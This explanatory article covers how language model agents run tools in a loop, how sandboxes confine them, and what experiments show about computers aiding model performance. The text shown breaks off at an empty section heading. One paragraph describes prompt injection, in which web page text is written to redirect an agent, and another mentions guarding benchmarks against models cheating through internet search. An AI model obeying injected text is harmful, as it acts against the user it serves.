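# How language models come to act as agents when given tools and a computer

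## What does it mean to give a language model a computer?

A language model agent is a system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, operates a computer to carry out a task. Someone describes the task in ordinary language, such as fixing a fault in a program or filling in a form on a website. The system then works in many small steps, running commands or clicking buttons and reading the results, until the model produces a final reply. Examples include Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. Researchers disagree about how much of the system's behaviour comes from the model itself, and about whether the system pursues goals in any serious sense.

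The model at the centre only takes in a sequence of tokens, which are whole numbers standing for words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation. Nothing in that procedure opens a file or moves a mouse. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". Other software carries out whatever the model appears to do on a computer, in response to text the model wrote.

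### From text to action

A tool call is structured text that a model outputs to have outside software do something, such as run a command. A developer writes a list of the available tools, with each tool's name, description and arguments, and this list goes into the model's input. A program outside the model, called the scaffold (many developers say "harness"), handles the calls. When the model's output contains a call in the agreed format, the scaffold extracts the name and arguments, performs the operation and puts the result into the model's next input. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of the field (Zhu and Cai, 2026), lists the minimum that a scaffold must specify: the standing instructions, the available actions, the form in which results reach the model, what to do when the text grows too long, and when to stop.

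A language model produces a correctly formed tool call the same way it produces any other text, because that text is likely given the input. Early systems made such calls likely by including a few worked examples in the input. Companies now train models to produce them. Anthropic, for example, has trained its Claude models on thousands of successful runs that use the exact formats of its tools for running commands, editing files and controlling a screen.

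One call rarely finishes a job, so the scaffold repeats the exchange in what is called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop OpenAI built for Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs on a user's own machine. The scaffold assembles a prompt from general instructions, the tool definitions, a note on what the model may change, the current folder's name and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends it all back. If the reply contains only a message for the user, the loop ends. The sample code in Anthropic's manual page *Computer use tool* does this in a couple of dozen lines, including a default limit of ten rounds to prevent runaway costs.

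The model retains nothing from one round to the next, so the scaffold must send it the whole history again each time. If each round adds k tokens, the prompt after n rounds is nk tokens long, but the scaffold has sent a total of k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1)/2 tokens. A hundred rounds of 1,000 tokens make a final prompt of 100,000 tokens and a total of about five million. Providers avoid most of the repeated computation by storing the results for the unchanged beginning of the prompt. Bolin writes that the computation needed to run the model then grows linearly instead of quadratically.

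This kind of storage does not enlarge the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a scaffold for programming tasks that keeps the five most recent results in full and cuts each older one to a single line.

### The computer itself

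In the simplest case, the scaffold connects the model to a shell, a program that runs typed commands on a computer. People usually use a shell through a terminal, a window where they type commands and read the output. The commands can start other programs and act on the file system, the computer's tree of folders and files. The computer gives the run a memory outside the prompt. A file the model created in its second step is still there in its thirtieth, even if the scaffold has since cut the record of creating it from the prompt.

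A command can also delete files or send them elsewhere, so developers usually confine the model. A virtual machine is a program that imitates a complete computer, with its own operating system. A container is lighter because it shares the core of the host's operating system, but it has its own file system and limits on memory and processor time. Either can serve as a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where a model can run commands without affecting the host machine. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the manual for connecting Claude to a widely used shell, includes a sample filter that admits only approved commands, with a warning that the filter catches obvious mistakes and that the real protection is isolation. OpenAI uses "sandbox" more loosely in Codex CLI, for restrictions on files and network access on the user's own machine. Bolin notes that these restrictions cover only the built-in shell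 tool, and any tools the user adds must supply their own.

### A worked example

Suppose a user has some files on a sandboxed computer and asks how many lines in the server log report errors. The model's prompt contains this question, some instructions and the definition of one tool, a shell.

The model first outputs a remark that it needs to find the log, then a tool call with the command `ls -R`, which lists a folder and everything beneath it. The output ends there, and the scaffold recognises the call, passes the command to the shell and appends what the shell prints to the prompt. The listing contains a file named `README.txt` and a folder named `logs`, with `server.log` inside it.

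The scaffold now queries the model with the longer prompt. The model writes `grep -c ERROR server.log`, which counts the lines containing the word ERROR. The command is wrong because it points to the current folder, and the file is in `logs`. The scaffold cannot detect this, so it runs the command as written and returns the shell's output, `grep: server.log: No such file or directory`, with a marker for a failed call.

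In the third round, the model's input includes that error message, which makes a corrected command a likely continuation. The model writes that the path lacks the folder name, then produces `grep -c ERROR logs/server.log`. The shell prints 17. The scaffold appends the number to the input and queries the model a fourth time. This time the model gives the answer as 17 lines and makes no tool call, so the scaffold displays the answer and stops.

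The model chose each command, made the mistake, corrected it and wrote the answer. The scaffold offered the tool, executed the commands, returned the results to the model and ended the run. The same scaffold code would have worked for a question about photographs or tax returns. `grep` did the counting, and the model never received any of the log's lines. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) builds the model's limited view into its formal account, which treats the agent as a controller in a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical description of choosing actions step by step when only part of the world's state is visible.

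The trajectory of the run is the full record of its four outputs and three results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the computer when the run ends. A booking agent may report that a flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, the number in the log example could be wrong, because the loop stopped when the model made no further tool call and nothing checked the number. The command would have missed a line with lowercase "error" and counted a line reading "0 ERRORS".

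### Reasoning between the actions

The practice of writing remarks before commands, as the model did in the log, comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which proposed mixing actions with passages of reasoning, or "thoughts". In the paper's notation, an agent at step t has the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The agent chooses its next action by a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which assigns a probability to every possible action given the context. In the log example, o₁ is the question, a₁ the listing command and o₂ the listing. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from A, the commands that the environment accepts, to A ∪ L, where L is the whole of language. A thought changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation, but it is added to the context and so affects every later action.

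Yao and colleagues tested the combination of thoughts and actions on PaLM-540B, a Google model. The prompt included a few worked examples, and the model could take three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. On FEVER, a test of checking claims, the combination scored 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for actions alone and 56.3% for thoughts alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page, it scored 27.4%, which was better than actions alone (25.7%) but worse than thoughts alone (29.4%). One common failure was that the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

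The larger gains came in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, where ReAct beat specially trained systems by 34 percentage points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that interleaved reasoning produced these gains. In its experiments, success in ALFWorld depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and even swapping in synonyms hurt performance. This is a serious objection for prompted models of that period, but it does not apply to the loop itself, which later systems kept.

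### Command line and screen

With a shell, the model writes text and gets text back. In their survey *Terminal Agents*, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) regard this as the main attraction of the command line, because error messages, logs and test results all arrive as text, which language models handle natively. But the shell tool that Anthropic documents cannot operate programs with windows and buttons, or commands that wait for someone to type something, such as a password.

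Screen control uses the same loop as before, with screenshots as observations and mouse and keyboard input as actions. The scaffold sends a screenshot to the model, which must accept images as well as text. The model responds with a call, such as a left click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down. The scaffold carries out the click on a virtual display and returns a new screenshot when the model requests one. Anthropic currently offers 17 operations, including typing, scrolling, dragging and enlarging a region with small print.

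To count the errors in the log this way, the model would have to open a file manager, double-click the file, open a search box, type the word and read the total off the screen, if the program shows one. Each click must land on the right spot. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* says that teaching Claude to count pixels accurately was critical when the company first built the feature. The model saw the screen as a series of screenshots, so it could miss a notification that appeared and disappeared between two of them.

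Screen control lets a model use software that it can't operate any other way. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use*, a product announcement, quotes a customer whose agents work in such healthcare and insurance systems. The customer's longest claims task fell from 32 minutes to 13 with an updated tool that lets the model issue several actions at once. The announcement also introduces a web browser tool that provides a page's structure along with its image, so the model can specify a field instead of a position. Developers often combine methods, and Anthropic's sample request for screen control also gives the model a shell and a text editor.

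The model receives whatever the computer returns in the same input as the user's instructions. A web page can therefore contain text written to redirect the model, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Anthropic trains Claude to resist these attacks but warns that Claude sometimes still follows such text.

### A short history

ReAct appeared in October 2022 with its small Wikipedia interface. On March 30, 2023, Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop with access to the web and to files, and relied on the model to break a user's goal into smaller tasks. It spread quickly among programmers, who found that it got stuck in loops, invented facts and was expensive to run. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) noted its limited engagement with the real world and the lack of benchmarks for it. In 2024, SWE-agent connected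 GPT-4 Turbo to a shell with extra commands designed for language models, and this interface itself raised the score. SWE-agent solved 12.47% of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from Python software, while the best earlier system, which could not interact with a computer, had solved 3.8%. Anthropic released screen control to developers as a public beta on October 22, 2024 (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*). Claude then scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks on which people generally score 70–75%. Anthropic has since reported that the best models score above 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a vetted portion of SWE-bench. Terminal agents became everyday products in 2025 and 2026, with Claude Code, Codex CLI (launched in April 2025) and Gemini CLI all combining command execution with sandboxes and requests for the user's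 approval. Bin and colleagues find that developers now increasingly optimise the scaffold and the running environment in their own right.

### What engineers mean by "agent"

For Yang and colleagues, a language model acts as an agent when it repeatedly takes actions in an environment and receives feedback. The log-counting run meets this definition, but a model answering one question from its training does not. The term applies to a combination, which Zhu and Cai write as S = (M, H, E, U), for the model, the harness, the environment and the user or institution that hands over the task. They also complain that people say "more agentic" of a stronger model, a richer scaffold, a longer task or a more consequential environment, although none of these implies the others. For example, a weak model may have the password to a bank account while a strong one has no tools. The engineering term doesn't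 imply wanting or intending, which are central to many philosophical definitions of agency. Until those definitions come up, "agent" here means a model and a scaffold running in a loop.

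## What does a computer add to what a model can do?

Products such as Claude Code combine a computer with carefully written instructions, ready-made tools and a model trained to use them, so their success does not show how much the computer itself contributes. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate that contribution by giving the same models the same questions with and without a nearly bare computer, without additional training for the comparison. They call the setup LLM-in-Sandbox, a name that also appeared in the paper's earlier title.

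### The LLM-in-Sandbox experiment

The sandbox was a Linux container with Python, a few scientific libraries and internet access. The model had three tools: the bash shell, an editor for viewing and changing files, and "finish", which ended the run. The model had to install or write anything else it needed. The scaffold limited each run to 100 turns (passes through the agent loop) and read the answer from a file at an agreed location. In the comparison condition, the model answered directly in text.

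Sandboxes had already proved useful in programming, so Cheng and colleagues tested six other areas. The mathematics questions were the 30 problems of a 2025 American competition, and each model attempted every problem 16 times. The tests also included 650 undergraduate physics problems, 450 multiple-choice questions in chemistry and 500 in medicine. Another 100 questions, with four attempts at each, required reading sets of long documents. The last 300 tested whether a model follows exact instructions that a program can verify. Because the models could search the internet, the team reworded the problems to prevent cheating and read a sample of the trajectories.

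The table gives the change in each model's score, in percentage points, when it had the sandbox.

| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
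| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

Scores rose in 34 of the 42 comparisons. In mathematics, Qwen3-Coder went from 26.0% to 41.5% and GPT-5 from 87.8% to 97.9%. Some losses were just as large. GPT-5 fell from 55.8% to 49.0% in biomedicine, MiniMax-M2 from 73.0% to 61.3% in instruction following, and Qwen3-4B, by far the smallest of the seven models, from 46.0% to 32.5% in mathematics.

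Averaged over the six strong models (all but Qwen3-4B), scores rose by 8.2 points in mathematics, about 5 in physics and in instruction following, 4.3 in chemistry and 2.0 with long documents, but fell by 0.4 in biomedicine. The paper's summary that strong models gained consistently in every subject is therefore too generous. Many of the small differences are also within the range of chance. For example, GPT-5's gain of 0.5 points in chemistry amounts to about two questions out of 450.

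### Inside three runs

Cheng and colleagues print parts of several trajectories. In the chemistry task, the model had to predict properties of molecules from compound names alone. It first installed RDKit, a chemistry library, but RDKit failed to load because it conflicted with another library in the sandbox. By turn 8 the model had changed its approach and was installing Java. At turn 12 it looked up the latest version of OPSIN, a free program that translates systematic chemical names into molecular structures, and installed it at turn 14. At turn 18 it ran OPSIN on a file of names and got back a molecular structure written as a string of symbols.

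Chemistry's naming rules are strict enough that a program can apply them exactly, whereas a model working in text has to reproduce them from its training. In a demonstration on Cheng and colleagues' project page, the model answers a similar question by downloading a package for PubChem, a public database of compounds. This is closer to looking up the answer than to applying the rules, and the chemistry scores don't distinguish between the two.

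In the long-document task, the model had to find specific information in industry reports of more than 100,000 tokens. It listed the files at turn 5. At turn 8 it searched them for "infringement" with `grep`, which printed the matching lines with their line numbers, and at turn 9 it displayed lines 240 to 280, around one of the matches. Later it wrote a Python script to extract sentences that mentioned both an infringement and an industry. Searching by keyword works well when the right word is obvious, but this search would have missed a passage about "violations".

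In the instruction-following task, the model had to write three sentences about medieval history with exactly the same number of characters and no word in common. A language model receives tokens instead of letters, which makes counting characters awkward, so the model wrote a short script to count them. The sentences in its first attempt had 90, 95 and 91 characters, and two of them contained "the". By turn 12 it had written a different program that combined template sentences about politics, religion and law in every possible way and kept the 363 combinations that satisfied both rules. The program did not test whether the sentences were good history or good prose, and the benchmark scores only rules that a program can verify.

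A computer also lets a model produce kinds of output that a text-only model cannot. In further demonstrations, the models installed graphics and music software and wrote programs that used it to make an interactive map of a trip to Tokyo, a conference poster, an 11-second birthday video and a short piano piece. Cheng and colleagues concede that the video is simple and that the music is less expressive than human work.

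### How much the models used the computer, and at what cost

The team measured how common such behaviour was by searching the models' commands for typical patterns, such as `pip install` for outside resources, `grep` for work on files, and numerical solvers or long loops for computation. In the six models other than Qwen3-4B, 6.2% of turns drew on outside resources, 21.1% worked on files and 12.5% computed something. Their runs lasted 12.6 turns on average. Computation was most frequent in mathematics, at 43.4% of turns, and use of outside resources was most frequent in chemistry, at 18.4%. The biomedicine runs were the shortest, at 6.5 turns.

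Qwen3-4B averaged 23.7 turns per run but used outside resources in 0.8% of them, and files and computation in 2.9% each. It also did less of this work in absolute terms. At those rates, an average run had about 0.7 turns of file work, compared with 2.7 for the other models. Cheng and colleagues write that the model "wanders". It was the only model of its size in the experiment, so the result may not hold for small models in general.

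In most subjects, the sandbox raised the number of tokens used per question. DeepSeek's average in chemistry rose from 3,600 to 22,000. With long documents, the sandbox reduced token use because most of the text stayed in the files. Qwen3-Coder's average there fell from about 103,000 tokens to 13,000, which is the basis for the paper's claim that a sandbox can cut token use by a factor of eight. Its score also fell slightly. Over all six subjects, the four models in this part of the study used between 0.49 and 0.84 times as many tokens with the sandbox as without it. Without the long documents, every model used more tokens with the sandbox, from about 1.2 times as many for MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 to 5.9 times as many for Qwen3-Coder. Waiting for commands to run took less than 4% of the total time.

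### What the comparison can support

The instructions in Cheng and colleagues' study strongly favored using the computer, although the team says the models' use of it arose naturally from interacting with it and not from a predefined workflow. The published system prompt, which the team adjusted slightly for each subject, has a section headed "workflow" that told the model it "MUST write code to a file and execute it". The prompt also encouraged installing packages and running experiments, described a more computational approach as better, and forbade writing an answer such as "A" directly into a program.

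The prompt didn't mention OPSIN or a search over sentence templates, so the models found those methods themselves. But their general habit of turning to code came at least partly from following instructions. The prompt may also help explain the losses in biomedicine. Medical questions often depend on knowledge and judgement, and an instruction to derive every answer by computation could get in the way. A run with the same tools and neutral instructions would show how much the wording matters.

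The claim that strong models benefit is also partly true by definition, because for its case studies the paper defines strong models as those that score better with the sandbox than without it. Grouping the models by general ability would divide them differently. Without the sandbox, Qwen3-Coder scored 26.0% in mathematics and 48.7% in chemistry, well below the 46.0% and 56.4% of the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Yet the sandbox raised Qwen3-Coder's scores in both subjects and lowered Qwen3-4B's. Qwen3-Coder is a specialised programming model, which suggests that practice with code mattered more here than skill in the subject. After reinforcement learning in the sandbox, Qwen3-4B did better with the sandbox than without it in all six subjects.

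The scores alone do not show why a computer sometimes helps, but other research suggests three reasons: exact computation, storage outside the context window, and the chance to check an answer against results.

### Exact computation

When a language model writes out a long calculation, every step carries some risk of error, while a program carries out the same steps correctly however many there are. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) measured this difference with a puzzle whose length they could vary, in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*.

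The puzzle has a hidden formula with many terms. Each term is the product of three variables that can be 0 or 1, and has a switch that turns it on or off. The formula outputs 1 if an odd number of active terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The model receives the first g terms and 32 new examples with their outputs, and must identify the next term. To do so, it can calculate the known terms for each example, remove their effect from the output and find the three variables that account for what remains. There are 220 ways to choose three variables out of twelve, so a random guess is right about 0.5% of the time.

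About half of the 255 known terms are active in each example, so there are roughly 32 × 127.5 = 4,080 products to evaluate. A solver that got one product in a thousand wrong would evaluate them all correctly 0.999⁴⁰⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7% of the time.

Koplow and colleagues tested two leading models of 2026, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8. Without tools, Sol solved 10 of 10 puzzles with 15 known terms, and Opus solved 6 of 10. With 255 known terms, Sol solved 1 of 100 and Opus solved none. When the models could run code, Sol solved 44 of the 46 puzzles it completed at that length, and Opus solved 49 of 50.

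In this puzzle, at least, the benefit came from running the program, rather than from setting out a method by writing it. The team tested this with two smaller Qwen3 models. Each first solved a step with code, then had to find the next term without running anything. The whole record, including the working program, stayed in the model's context, and the model had three chances to revise its answer. Accuracy never exceeded 0.4%.

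The puzzle suits a program unusually well. In less tidy problems, the model must first turn a description into something a computer can run. *MathConstraint* (2026), a benchmark of 329 combinatorial problems, tests this skill. Access to Python changed the models' ranking as well as their scores, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet gained the most, from 18.5% to 70.5%. Grok 4.20 used a specialised constraint solver in 44% of its calls, while the Claude models mostly wrote loops that tried every possibility.

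A code tool can make a model's final answers more accurate while making its reasoning worse, and a benchmark that grades only final answers would record this as an improvement. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) found that a code tool raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points, but models without the tool won up to 41.5% more often in side-by-side comparisons of reasoning. Errors shifted from arithmetic to faulty logic and unjustified assumptions, and the reasoning became less coherent the more often a model called the tool.

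### Solutions that text alone cannot reach

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue that tools enlarge the set of solutions a model can reach. The examples so far don't establish this, because the computer may only have made the model more reliable at things it could already do. Let q(y | x) be the probability that a text-only model produces the trajectory y given the problem x, and p(y | x) the probability for the same model with a tool. A model's support is the set of trajectories with a probability above zero. A trajectory with a probability of one in a billion billion is useless in practice, so they also define the empirical support, which includes only trajectories with a probability of at least some small number ε.

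Their first proof uses an imaginary function H that returns m random bits for each input, and always the same bits for the same input. Suppose the solution y* contains H(x). A model with a tool that computes H can simply call it. A text-only model has to guess the bits, so

q(y* | x) = p(y* | x) · 2⁻ᵐ.

For m = 256 the last factor is about 10⁻⁷⁷. We can therefore choose an ε between the two probabilities, so that y* is in the empirical support of the model with the tool but not in that of the model without it. Lin and Xu argue that adding a tool loses nothing, because the model can still produce every text-only solution by not using the tool.

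That last step is not enough to prove the theorem. A model that can ignore its tool may still write text-only solutions less often than it would without the tool, so the probability of a good one could fall below ε. GPT-5's loss in biomedicine may be an example. The function H is also a special case, because most real calculations have steps that someone could follow in writing and H has none.

Lin and Xu's second argument is about how many tokens such calculations take. A Python loop that tests n numbers takes a few dozen tokens whether n is ten or ten million. Writing out the same work takes more tokens as n grows. At ten tokens per number, ten million numbers take 100 million tokens. So for any token budget B, there is a problem size at which the program fits but the written version doesn't. Lin and Xu call the set of strategies that fit within B the feasible support, and conclude that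 it is strictly larger with a tool.

This is the more convincing argument, but it compares two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, and a different algorithm might reach the same answer in fewer steps. For example, a model can add up the numbers from 1 to ten million with the formula n(n + 1)/2, without a loop. The argument also leaves out the time and memory the program itself requires.

Lin and Xu tested two versions of Qwen3-8B, one with Python and one text-only, on 512 hard competition problems. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 256 attempts was right. The Python version solved 82.0% of the problems and the text-only version 68.4%. Of all the problems, 15.4% were solved only by the Python version and 1.8% only by the text-only version. Python still gave an advantage of about nine percentage points on the problems that another language model rated least suited to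 computation.

A program can help with a problem that doesn't start as a calculation. In one trajectory, the model was asked which pairs of whole numbers up to 100 allow a certain polygon to exist. It reduced the geometry to an equation by reasoning in text, then wrote a program that searched for a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs.

However, the Python version had gone through reinforcement learning with the tool, while the text-only version seems to have been the ordinary Qwen3-8B, so training could account for part of the gap. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because Lin and Xu cite earlier work in which text-only reinforcement learning improved the success rate on the first attempt but not over very many attempts.

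### Storage outside the context window

*PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that play long games. It distinguishes accessed information, which is currently in the model's context window, from accessible information, which the model can reach through its tools. A text-only model has nothing beyond its context window. Lin and Xu extend their token argument to this case. A model working only in text cannot carry out a method that needs more working memory than the window can hold, but a model with a computer can keep the data in a file, as long as each step reads and writes only a little.

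Cheng and colleagues tested storage by putting long documents either in the prompt or in files, with a sandbox available both times. Claude scored 11.9% with the documents in the prompt and 61.8% with them in files, while the average for the seven models rose from 35.6% to 49.6%. Without a sandbox, and with the documents in the prompt, Claude scored 60.5% and the average was 47.6%. Using files therefore improved on ordinary reading by only 1.3 points for Claude and 2.0 points on average. Claude's large gain from files within the sandbox mostly reflects its 11.9% score with the documents in the prompt, and that low score needs explaining.

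A token limit is a plausible cause. A long-document run in the sandbox could contain at most 131,072 tokens, counting the prompt, the model's output and everything the computer returned. The document sets average 99,325 tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), which created the benchmark. That leaves about 31,700 tokens for instructions, reasoning and commands. The legal documents are longer and leave only about 14,500. Claude's settings allowed 60,000 tokens of reasoning. Without the sandbox, the documents did not count towards its output limit.

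But the limit applied to every model, and GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2 still scored 66.3% and 61.0% with the documents in the prompt. DeepSeek dropped to 16.8%, although its runs without a sandbox averaged only about 90,000 tokens, including the documents. The system prompt may have contributed, since it told the model to find answers by running code, which is hard when the text is not in a file. A count of the runs that hit the limit would show which explanation is right. Either way, the 50-point rise is better evidence that DeepSeek's runs failed when the documents were in the prompt than that files are useful.

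The case for files is much clearer when the text doesn't fit into the context window. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) ran the coding agent OpenCode with GPT-5, again with the input either in the prompt or in a file. In one test, the agent had to answer questions about collections of 1,000 documents, each totaling 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than the 272,000 GPT-5 accepts. The agent scored 94% with the documents in a file and 0% with them in the prompt.

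Their results were mixed on OOLONG, a test whose 131,000-token inputs fit in the models' context windows. The agent has to classify nearly every line by its meaning and then combine the results, so searching for keywords helps little. Moving the text to a file raised the score with GPT-5 from 32% to 52% but lowered it with Qwen3-Coder-480B from 36% to 24%. For such tasks, Zhang and colleagues let the program call a language model on one piece of the text after another. On a harder version of OOLONG that requires comparing pairs of entries, OpenCode with a file scored 4.8 out of 100, while Zhang and colleagues' system scored 58.0.

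Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) found a similar division in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, where they trained models on short inputs and tested them on inputs 2 to 64 times as long. Keeping the text outside the context window generally helped the models handle the longer inputs. For tasks such as tracing links through a network, plain code was enough, because a program that works on a short input also works on a long one. When the answer depended on the meaning of each piece of text, programs that could call a model on the pieces worked best.

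### Checking against results

A computer can also give a model evidence that it has made a mistake, as the script did when it counted 90, 95 and 91 characters. To see how much this can help, suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts and the attempts are independent. A checker accepts or rejects each answer, and the model submits the first answer the checker accepts.

With a perfect checker, five attempts fail only if all five are wrong, which happens with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. The model succeeds 83% of the time.

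Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 20% of the wrong ones. In any one attempt, the probability of a right answer that passes is 0.30, and the probability of a wrong answer that passes is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. The checker therefore accepts 44% of attempts and rejects 56%. It accepts at least one of five with probability 1 − 0.56⁵ ≈ 0.945, and an accepted answer is right with probability 0.30/0.44 ≈ 0.68. Multiplying the two gives a success rate of 64%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general formula for N attempts,

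S(N) = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ),

where a is the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the probability that the checker accepts it at all.

| Attempts | Success, perfect checker | Success, checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers | Wrong answer accepted by that checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 14% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% | 22% |
| 5 | 83% | 64% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 68% | 32% |
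| 20 | over 99% | 68% | 32% |

With the imperfect checker, the success rate can never exceed a/s, which is about 68% here. Failures are also harder to notice. With a perfect checker, 17% of five-attempt runs end without an approved answer, so the user knows they failed, but the imperfect checker approves a wrong answer in 30% of runs. Rejecting right answers does less lasting harm. A checker that approved half of the right answers and no wrong ones would give a success rate of 56% after five attempts, and further attempts would keep raising it toward 100%.

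Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, demonstrated this ceiling for programming. They took model-written programs that had passed the tests in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and ran them on a much larger set of hidden tests. Among the programs that had passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more often faulty. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the team penalized faulty programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Proof checkers are an exception because they accept only valid proofs, so a model can safely keep trying.

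Retrying helps less than the formula suggests for a problem of average difficulty, because real attempts are not independent. In data that Iyengar analysed, the model Llama-3-8B solved competition problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 96% of the time, but the measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Checkers also tend to make the same mistakes. When eight language models judged answers to a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of them.

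Feedback lets a model use each new attempt to correct the last. In Koplow and colleagues' puzzle with 127 known terms, one run of code was often enough for the larger Qwen3 model, while the smaller one became reliable only after running and correcting its program several times.

Good checks are much easier to find in some subjects than in others, which fits the broad pattern of the LLM-in-Sandbox scores. Most models gained in instruction following and mathematics, where a program can count characters or put a candidate solution back into an equation. The average gain disappeared in biomedicine, where no command in the sandbox can confirm a diagnosis. However, MiniMax-M2 lost 11.7 points in instruction following, so a model may do worse even where a check is easy to write.

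## Does the behaviour come from the model, its training or the software around it?

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the same computer and instructions helped Qwen3-Coder in mathematics but hurt Qwen3-4B, so the difference came from what the models had learned beforehand. Models first learn in pretraining, by predicting a very large body of existing text. Companies then train them on examples of good work and with reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

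The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sums up an agent as "LLM + Harness". The "LLM" term combines pretraining and later training, although they contribute different things. Zhu and Cai's four meanings of "more agentic" (a stronger model, a richer scaffold, a longer task, a more consequential environment) work better as a checklist. A comparison isolates one of the four only if the other three stay the same. Zhu and Cai also distinguish choosing better actions with a fixed set of tools from having more tools. Training mostly affects the choices, while the scaffold determines which tools are available.

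### What pretraining supplies

Public text includes manuals, programs and forum threads in which someone posts a command, the error it produced and a correction. A model that predicts such text well has to learn which commands exist and what people usually try after an error. That knowledge can be enough for simple tool use. In the ReAct experiments, PaLM-540B needed only a few worked examples in its prompt to use a tool.

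Researchers can rarely measure directly how much pretraining contributes to a behaviour, but they can compare model families. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) counted how often models wrote code while reasoning about mathematics and logic problems. Qwen2.5-7B had this habit before reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost never wrote code before or after the same kind of training. The two models worked on partly different problems, and the Llama version had already had instruction training, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

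### How a reward for the answer changes the steps

In reinforcement learning on whole tasks, the training software gives the model the same task several times, often 8 or 16. The attempts differ because the software picks each token with some randomness. Each attempt runs through the agent loop to the end, and a checker then scores only the final answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

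The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the others. If attempt i earned the reward rᵢ and the group's average is r̄, the advantage of that attempt is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄.

Many versions also rescale this number. The algorithm adjusts the model slightly so that, in the same context, the tokens it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The update usually skips command output, because the model didn't write it.

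Suppose a question depends on a document in a folder, and a model answers it correctly in three of eight attempts. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.375. Each right attempt then has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of 0.625, and each wrong one has −0.375. The model opened the document in all three right attempts and in one of the wrong ones. Opening it therefore gets a total weight of 3 × 0.625 − 0.375 = 1.5, and answering without it gets 4 × (−0.375) = −1.5. Training makes the model more likely to open the document, even though the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

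If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) describes this problem in mathematics, where the model had little to learn from when none of 16 attempts succeeded. The method strengthens behaviour the model already shows occasionally, so it depends on pretraining or earlier examples to produce the first successes. It also gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so a pointless search in a successful run gets as much credit as the command that found the answer.

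### Training with documents hidden in files

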